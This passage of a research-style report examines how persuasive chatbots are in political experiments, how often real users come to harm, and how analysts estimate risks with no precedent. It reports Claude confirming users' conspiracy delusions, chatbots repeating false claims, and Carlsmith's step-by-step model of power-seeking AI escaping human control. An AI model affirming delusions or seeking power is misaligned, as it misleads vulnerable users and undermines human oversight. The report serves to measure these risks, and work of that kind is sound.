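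The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all eight strategies were about equally effective at getting signatures, which left little variation to correlate with. Another plausible explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. American voters in the *Nature* study showed a similar pattern. Chatbots changed the preferences of voters who opposed the candidate they argued for, and made that candidate's existing supporters say they were more likely to vote.

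This makes opinion surveys a poor guide to one kind of threat. A chatbot could change an election result without changing anyone's mind, by getting a party's less committed supporters to vote or by persuading them to stay at home. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and it usually happens days or weeks after the conversation rather than minutes.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

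Newer models are more persuasive than elite human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of human persuaders. Ordinary people recruited from a survey site shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and spending eight paid hours on research. The AI shifted them by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders.

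Forty-three debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and tried again. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. In the first round, the debaters had needed 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The coached debaters drew level only when the researchers gave the AI a similar delay and it wrote about 51 words per reply.

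The AI's advantage therefore comes from how much information it can deliver, and depends on people being willing to read it. For someone who skims the first two lines of each reply, the AI is closer to the slowed-down version. The advantage might also shrink on the telephone, because nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a few seconds, but these experiments covered only text.

An AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective.

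The 13 points are below the estimated maximum of 15.9 from 2025, although the issues differ too much for a strict comparison. Stronger models have since replaced even the newest ones in the experiment.

### What is left outside the laboratory

The people in these experiments had volunteered, and most were paid. Those in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could make them more suspicious than ordinary users, or more attentive. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues still consider attention the main obstacle in real life, because few people voluntarily sit through a dense political argument.

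The effect also fades. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, and in the *Nature* study about a third remained after a similar time. That is durable for political messages, but an estimate based on the immediate effect can still be almost three times too high for a vote one month away. A campaign could avoid much of the loss by waiting until the last week, but it would then be competing with other campaigns' advertising.

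Political opponents can use chatbots too. If both American campaigns had reached the same voters, Harris's gain of 2.1 points and Trump's of 1.4 would have left a net gain of 0.7 points for Harris, assuming the effects cancel out. They would not cancel out if only one side had the best model or controlled what a popular chatbot tells people. Fraud also lacks this offset, because no one contacts the victim to argue against the scammer.

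The effect on an election is much smaller still because few people use chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center report from late October 2026 that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. If each of them had one conversation as slanted as the pro-Harris one and the group shifted by 2.1 points, the overall shift would be 0.17 points. If two thirds of that faded before election day, about 0.06 points would remain, or 6 votes in 10,000.

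That would decide only a very close race. But the calculation counts only people who remember looking for election information, and it leaves out repeated conversations and those in which the chatbot brought up politics unprompted. Bode and Groome report that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler classified between 5% and 18% of queries as political in two collections, one from Grok and one of donated ChatGPT conversations. Neither collection is likely to be typical, but even 5% would be five times the 1% in the earlier example of a billion users, or 500 million political conversations a week.

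Most of the political queries asked for plain facts, such as the date of the election, and a wrong answer to these can do harm without persuading anyone. In an audit by Kevin Greene at Princeton, answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, with worse results in Spanish. If each of Pew's 8% asked one such question, 0.4% to 0.6% of all adults got a wrong answer. Most of them probably voted anyway, but an error about a registration deadline can prevent someone from voting.

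### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Before the 2024 elections, many people predicted a flood of convincing fakes, and some did appear. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts that up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters got automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. It also cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered any results.

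That finding rules out only large effects. An election happens once, with no control group, so a one-point shift could not be distinguished from the effects of everything else that moves votes.

AI was much more common in the American midterms of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made with AI. They were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). These figures measure the use of AI rather than its effect on voters, and most of the advertisements probably replaced conventional ones.

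Two cases from October 2026 involved more than cheaper production. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI says it detected and stopped the operation (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). In Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, one day after early voting began. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and says that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims as fact, so a voter who used them to check the rumour could have come away believing it.

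Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts also worry voters will start doubting authentic material. The persuasion experiments can't detect this effect because they measure opinions on the issue under discussion, not whether people still trust a genuine video the following week.

Campaigns have also started to hold the kind of conversation that researchers test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that use AI to text with voters, sometimes to persuade them. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that the chatbots may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A campaign that already has a voter's phone number doesn't need to buy the ads that made recruitment so expensive for Chen, Kalla and colleagues, though the voter still has to reply.

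### Are the fears overstated?

The best-known sceptics, Simon and Altay (2025), argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections, since the outsized effects many predicted for 2024 did not happen and traditional sources of influence mattered more. In a shorter piece, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they add that there are good reasons to think AI will not upend democracy anytime soon.

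Their account of 2024 looks right, and much of the later evidence supports them. Personalisation adds little, most of the effect fades within weeks, and few Americans asked a chatbot about the midterms. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment also supports them. It came closer to ordinary use than any of the other experiments and found almost no change.

The counterargument is that a small early effect can't show how large a technology's effects could become while its quality and use are both still rising. In mid-2024, Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned of a "false sense of security". That year's chatbots had not yet beaten champion debaters, and hardly any campaigns were using them to talk to voters. Both had changed by 2026.

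But the reply doesn't establish that the ceiling is high. The laboratory results put some limit on it. Participants were attentive and read long arguments that nobody rebutted, yet they typically shifted by only around 10 points on an issue and about 2 points in an American presidential vote. Mass persuasion would become much more harmful than it is now only if exposure grew far more than persuasiveness, most plausibly through assistants that people consult about everything and whose owners can slant the answers.

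Campaigns that text voters with AI could settle part of the dispute by leaving out a random group and then using public voting records to compare turnout. The petition results suggest that the effect on turnout is the larger one, and this test would measure it under real conditions, without paying anyone to read the messages.

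## How often harm occurs in real use

Experiments measure how a chatbot affects volunteers. Ranking threats also requires a base rate, which is how often people are harmed in real use. An analyst calculates it by dividing the number of cases by the number of people or conversations in which a case could have occurred, and states the period the count covers.

The number of harm cases counted depends on what counts as a case and whether anyone is looking. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not at first see how many users were having disturbing conversations because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of distress. The definition can matter just as much. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative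 AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The share about mental health was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when they counted every conversation that touched on the subject.

The rate of harm can look low because the total includes many conversations that carry almost no risk. Anthropic reports that about 40% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involve software development, where few people are in danger of losing touch with reality. If programmers doubled their use, the rate of delusional conversations would fall by more than a quarter, although just as many people would be having them.

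Anthropic's main count may not be representative of the whole year, because it comes from a single week shortly before Christmas 2025, when loneliness and family conflict may be more common than in March.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A person is disempowered, in this sense, if they end up with false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations.

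Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations in which disempowerment was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for every type of disempowerment, using written criteria with examples. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe level:

- **Reality distortion, 1 in 1,300 conversations.** The chatbot confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. In some conversations Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them.
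- **Value-judgement distortion, 1 in 2,100.** The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict without question.
- **Action distortion, 1 in 6,000.** The user hands over many decisions and actions. Some people had Claude write all their romantic messages, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

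These rates measure "disempowerment potential", not harm. The researchers could not see what users valued or what they did after closing the chat, so they counted the kinds of conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this with a doctor, who could override a patient's wishes by controlling the treatment and much of what the patient knows about the illness, though a good doctor would not.

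The three types differ in how likely they are to have caused harm. A chatbot that tells a frightened person that the conspiracy is real has probably done some damage already, while someone who lets a chatbot write all their difficult messages may be happy with the results. The sum of the three rates would therefore be hard to interpret, and it could count some conversations more than once.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of all conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The researchers found no signs of actual disempowerment involving value judgements.

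About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about a tenth of those showed signs that it had happened. For action distortion, the share was about 2%. The 1 in 2,100 figure includes moderate cases, which are much more common than severe ones, so comparing it with the 1 in 1,300 for severe reality distortion doesn't show how often severe cases lead to actual distortion.

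Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. People who still hold a false belief don't know there is anything to report, so a company that relied on complaints would miss most delusions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had come to regret a judgement or action.

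The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion at Claude's rate. The rate could be higher for a chatbot that more people use to talk about their relationships, and fewer than 76,000 people might be affected, because one person in a long delusional episode could account for dozens of those conversations.

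The rates may already be out of date. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people became more willing to confide in Claude or a different mix of people left ratings. Models seem to have improved since then. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published tests of 77 versions of leading models, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

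### False alarms

To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations for the three types of disempowerment and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

A one-level difference can substantially change the rate of severe cases, because moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of all severe ratings. The check can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers picked many severe conversations for it. They also found that the first, smaller model wrongly threw out about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Correcting for this would raise the published rates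 only slightly.

When cases are rare, false alarms distort a measured rate far more than missed cases do. Suppose a detector flags 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.9% of harmless conversations (its specificity). It scans 1.3 million conversations, and the true rate is 1 in 1,300.

There are 1,000 real cases, and the detector flags 900 of them. There are also 1,299,000 harmless conversations, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of those, or 1,299. Of the 2,199 alarms, only 900 are right, which is 41%. In general:

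**share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × true rate) ÷ [sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)]**

Anyone who counted every alarm as a case would report a rate of 1 in 590, more than twice the true one. A detector that found every real case would hardly help, since the share of correct alarms would rise only from 41% to 43%. Specificity makes a much bigger difference:

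| Specificity of the invented detector | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Rate it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12,990 | 6% | 1 in 94 |
| 99.9% | 1,299 | 41% | 1 in 590 |
| 99.99% | 130 | 87% | 1 in 1,260 |

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them:

**true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)**

Here the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. McBain and colleagues measured both kinds of error by having people code 370 conversations. Their classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, so it would flag 5% of a collection that contained no conversations about mental health. Under the broad definition it flagged 4.90%, so if those error rates apply there, the formula gives a true rate slightly below zero. The true rate must be above zero, since some people obviously do talk to ChatGPT about mental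 health. But 370 conversations are too few to estimate the specificity precisely, and if it were really 97%, the true rate would be about 2.3%. The true rate under the broad definition is therefore somewhere between almost nothing and a few percent.

Nobody has published a specificity for the severe ratings of Claude's conversations, but the results set a minimum. Only 0.076% of all conversations were rated severe for reality distortion, and false alarms can't exceed that share, so the specificity was at least 99.92%, higher than the invented detector's. Even so, anywhere from almost none to almost all of the severe ratings could be wrong.

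The signs of actual disempowerment have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues tested that part of the method on only a handful of real examples. If the model wrongly flagged signs of a false belief in one in ten of the 7,200 conversations it checked, those errors alone would produce the entire 0.048%.

The researchers warn against treating their numbers as precise. For a ranking, 1 in 1,300 is best read as "around one in a thousand, possibly much less". Having people reread a few hundred of the conversations rated severe would narrow the estimate a lot. Anthropic could start with those where users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, because clicking shares the full text with the company.

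### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that October, so these rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, with some in both groups.

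By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At one billion users, the same rates would give 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but it isn't clear that they still hold. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes how a California court combined lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported safer responses in tests. Neither publication gives new rates. Safer responses would not necessarily lower the rates, because people may already be in crisis when they start a chat.

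OpenAI also reports rates per message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate per user. The two rates for suicide are not comparable, because the rate per message covers both implicit and explicit signs, while the rate per user covers only explicit ones.

The weekly rate of 0.07% could mean a yearly rate anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week. Finding the actual yearly rate would require following the same users over time.

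OpenAI acknowledges that its detector raises false alarms, which it accepts to find enough of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for its errors.

### How many would be in crisis anyway?

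Even a perfect detector would count only people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. Some of them would be in crisis without it, and OpenAI published no comparison group. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of people have a period of suicidal planning in a given year, lasting eight weeks on average. About 0.15% of people would then be in such a period in any given week. If all of them told ChatGPT, OpenAI would see the rate it reported even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

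A real comparison would need the rate of the same signs over the same period among similar people who don't use chatbots. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* says there are not yet robust epidemiological data on the use of AI for mental health.

Comparing users with non-users would also be misleading. People with mental health problems may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so users could easily have more crises than non-users even if chatbots prevented some. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey in which 49% of American adults with a past or present mental health condition had used AI for mental health support, compared with 24% and 35% in two larger samples of adults in general. Another general sample found 47%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*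 found that 19.2% of young people had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health.

Chatbots may well prevent some crises. In the survey of young people, 92% of those who had asked for advice found it at least somewhat helpful. Such ratings may overstate the benefit, though, because Claude users also gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs.

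A randomised experiment would be the best way to establish causation. A company could give a safer model to a random half of its users a few months before the rest and compare how many crises each half has. This would measure how much harm a model's behaviour causes, but not the effect of having a chatbot at all. Researchers would need to use data from outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, because a new model might change how openly people talk about their distress without changing how ill they are.

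The experiment would also need more than 600,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth increase, from 0.07% to 0.084%. A university could hardly recruit that many, but a company with a billion users could.

Researchers could follow the same people over time and check whether their symptoms get worse after weeks of heavy chatbot use. This rules out stable differences between people as an explanation, but someone who is becoming ill may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness could be causing the use. Anthropic recommends user interviews, studies that follow users across several conversations, and randomised trials.

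Waiting for conclusive evidence can also leave people unprotected. A study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had troubling findings about heavy users, and it led to a proposal to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the proposal made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Doubts about the study were a fair reason not to calculate a rate of harm from it, but a weaker reason to withhold a simple reminder to take a break.

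### Fraud that victims blame on AI

Fraud is easier to count because many victims know how much money they lost. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, from scams that use fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and fabricated videos. According to PPC Land, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about all kinds of internet crime, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints therefore made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the losses.

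AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal, because a larger share of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, in which people tend to lose a lot of money with or without AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That is 71% of the total, compared with 41% for losses overall.

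The AI label is the least reliable part of these statistics. The FBI counted complaints that referenced AI, so a victim usually has to notice or suspect that AI was involved. Someone who believed a cloned voice may later assume it was a skilled human impostor. More convincing fakes are less likely to be counted, so recorded AI fraud could fall while the technology improves. The count could also include scams that didn't use AI, such as a fake trading robot that the scammer advertised as AI.

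Some fraud victims are too embarrassed to report it, and others don't know it is happening to them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI programme that has told more than 8,000 people since 2024 that they were falling victim to cryptocurrency investment fraud.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for the money lost in scams that used AI, but the harm AI added could be smaller, because some victims would have lost the same money anyway. For example, if a tenth of AI-assisted losses are reported and labelled as such, and half would have happened anyway, AI added about $4.5 billion in losses. If half are reported and labelled, and 90% would have happened anyway, it added only about $180 million. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but the FBI's data can't rule out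 either.

The data also can't show how fast AI fraud is growing. Total reported losses rose 26% in a year, but there is only one year of AI figures, so we can't tell how much of that rise is due to AI.

### What gets into the news

Public databases of AI incidents list cases from every kind of threat, but they rely largely on news reports. Before an incident appears in one, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI and tell a journalist. An editor then has to decide to publish the story, and whoever maintains the database has to find it. If 1,000 serious incidents happened every year, and the press covered 2% of them one year and 10% the next, the number of new entries would rise from 20 to 100 with no change in the harm.

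*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles, found through Google News, about people whose mental health had reportedly got worse in connection with a chatbot. The articles described only 36 cases, so counting articles would nearly double the number of people.

Of the 61 reports with complete information on severity, 35 described a suicide. These must be counts of articles, since there were only 36 cases, so a death that several newspapers covered is counted several times. Even without the duplicates, the reports would not be evidence that more than half of the people harmed by chatbots die, because a suicide is much more likely to make the news than a week of delusions that ends when a relative intervenes.

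The articles all appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. Google's ranking of news may explain part of this clustering, because the researchers looked at only the first 100 results for each search. The rest probably reflects growing interest in the subject. Most of the articles came from the United States, and the researchers read only those in English and French. Only one of the 61 reports relied on police or medical records, while more than half relied on chat logs or screenshots.

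Chung and colleagues say that their percentages describe news coverage, not the risk to users. The distortion is even worse in a ranking across threats, because press attention differs so much between them that sorting by number of entries would put the most newsworthy ones at the top. The death of a teenager may appear in dozens of newspapers, an $800 phone scam rarely appears in any, and a voter who quietly changes their mind after talking to a chatbot will never be in the news.

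News reports are much better at showing how a harm happens than how often it happens. A complete chat log from a single case can show which of the user's messages the chatbot should have challenged and when a safeguard failed. These details help an analyst write a realistic threat model, but a single case doesn't show how many other people had the same conversation.

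## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

No AI system has caused a pandemic or permanently escaped human control, so nobody can calculate a base rate for these threats by counting cases. Analysts still have to include a probability for each threat in a ranking, because leaving it out in effect sets it to zero.

To estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, analysts commonly look for similar past events, break the event into steps, ask experts how likely it is, or ask them how likely it would be under stated conditions. Estimates for a single threat can easily differ by a factor of ten.

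### Similar events in the past

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the new one closely enough to be informative. Even a class in which the event has never occurred can yield a probability, thanks to a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* tries, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it will happen on the next try:

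**(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is therefore 1 ÷ (n + 2). The chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). The table applies the rule to human extinction caused by AI, using three ways of counting the years so far.

| Years counted | n | Chance next year | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
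| Since our species appeared | about 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.025% |
| Since the field of AI got its name in 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 51% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | 4 | 17% | 94% |

None of the results is a sensible estimate, although the arithmetic is right in every row. Laplace's rule assumes that every possible rate is equally likely before anyone looks at the record, so it starts from a guess of 50%. Four years without an extinction lower that guess only to 17%, while 300,000 years bring it close to zero.

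The rule also gives every year equal weight. No program written in 1956 could have wiped out humanity, so most of the 70 years are poor evidence that AI is safe. If even today's systems are too weak to do it, the number of relevant years is zero, and the rule gives 50% for the first year in which systems are capable of it. The 300,000-year record has a different flaw, which is that people can only observe a history in which humans survived, however high the risk of extinction was.

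Counting deaths that AI has already caused doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that extrapolating from them would give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

Reference classes are more useful when part of the threat has happened before. People have tried to make biological weapons, and GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases with expert estimates. It estimates that if AI let an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI puts the increase at 12,000 additional expected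 deaths a year, which it values at about $100 billion. This implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of roughly $8 million per death. Readers who disagree with either number can substitute their own.

### Breaking the event into steps

An analyst who has no suitable record can list what would have to happen, estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The best-known example for loss of control comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six steps, all by 2070:

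1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
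5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. A year later, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable but prefers them to a phrase like "significant risk", mainly because they make it easier to see where people disagree. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

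The product is also a lower bound, because it covers only one route to the outcome. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the six steps. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. A ranking that compared this 5% with an estimate of pandemic risk from every source would understate AI risk relative to pandemic risk.

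Steps that depend on each other are harder to handle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps toward disaster has an 80% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the three together gives 9%. But the true probability of all three is 26%, because if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other steps more likely. The second step has a 72% chance once the first has happened, and the third has a 79% chance once both have. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

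Dependence can also make the product too high. A disaster that cost $1 trillion would frighten governments and companies, and they might then get better at preventing the next one. An analyst who overlooked this response would overestimate the probability of step 5.

The number of steps also affects the answer. Most people hesitate to give any step more than 90%, but ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

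Uncertainty about each step also skews the distribution of the product. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to publish the whole range, but expected harm depends on the average. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the probability to use is 3.1%, even though the risk is most likely to be 0.1%.

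### Asking experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Experts on AI and other threats took part alongside superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in politics and international affairs. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and earned rewards for persuasive arguments, but the two groups' forecasts hardly converged.

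By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was running a regular panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June of that year. The table gives medians from both projects.

| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 (tournament) | 12% | 2.13% |
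| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (panel) | 62% | 70% |

The experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters', but the superforecasters thought the much smaller event slightly more likely than the experts did. Superforecasters therefore seem to expect harm from AI but doubt that it would become enormous. The panel's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The public put the probability of the smaller event at only 35%.

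The tournament doesn't show which group is right about extinction. Experts know more about the technology, but people who are already worried about AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks. Carlsmith admits to a version of this problem, since he has mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were heavily selected for concern about it. Superforecasters have a better record, but it comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

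The organisation AI Impacts surveyed a wider group of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%, according to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* This figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3% because the survey question covered the long-run effects of AI that can do everything humans can, assumed that such AI would exist and set no deadline. "Extremely bad" can also include outcomes in which people survive.

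More than 1,000 researchers answered the newest survey, in December 2024, which asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median answer of about 2054. It adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be about 28 years earlier than that. Publishing at top AI conferences evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting AI progress, although this question was about AI's abilities rather than its dangers.

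Other methods, such as the Delphi method used in an MIT study, let experts revise their answers after seeing the rest of the group's. This can remove misunderstandings, but it can't supply evidence the whole group lacks.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else is true. It suits AI threats because a ranking should count only the harm that AI adds, and forecasters can estimate this by comparing a forecast that assumes AI is involved with one that assumes it isn't.

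The largest study of this kind for biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

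The difference is 1.2 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would be 1,200 expected deaths a year, which is a minimum because the epidemic could be much larger. GovAI's estimate of 12,000 is ten times as high, even though it covers only lone attackers. Most of the gap comes from severity, since GovAI's estimate implies an average of 1.4 million deaths. The two increases in probability are fairly close, at 1.2 and 0.85 points. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but GovAI also relied on expert judgement, so the estimates may share the same mistakes.

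The 2026 panel compared two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
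| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get one overall probability, an analyst also has to estimate how likely each future is. If rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress the other 80%, the risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If rapid progress has a 60% chance, the risk is 6.8%. This calculation leaves out the futures in between, and medians from a group needn't combine the way one person's forecasts should, but it shows how much the overall risk depends on the expected speed of progress.

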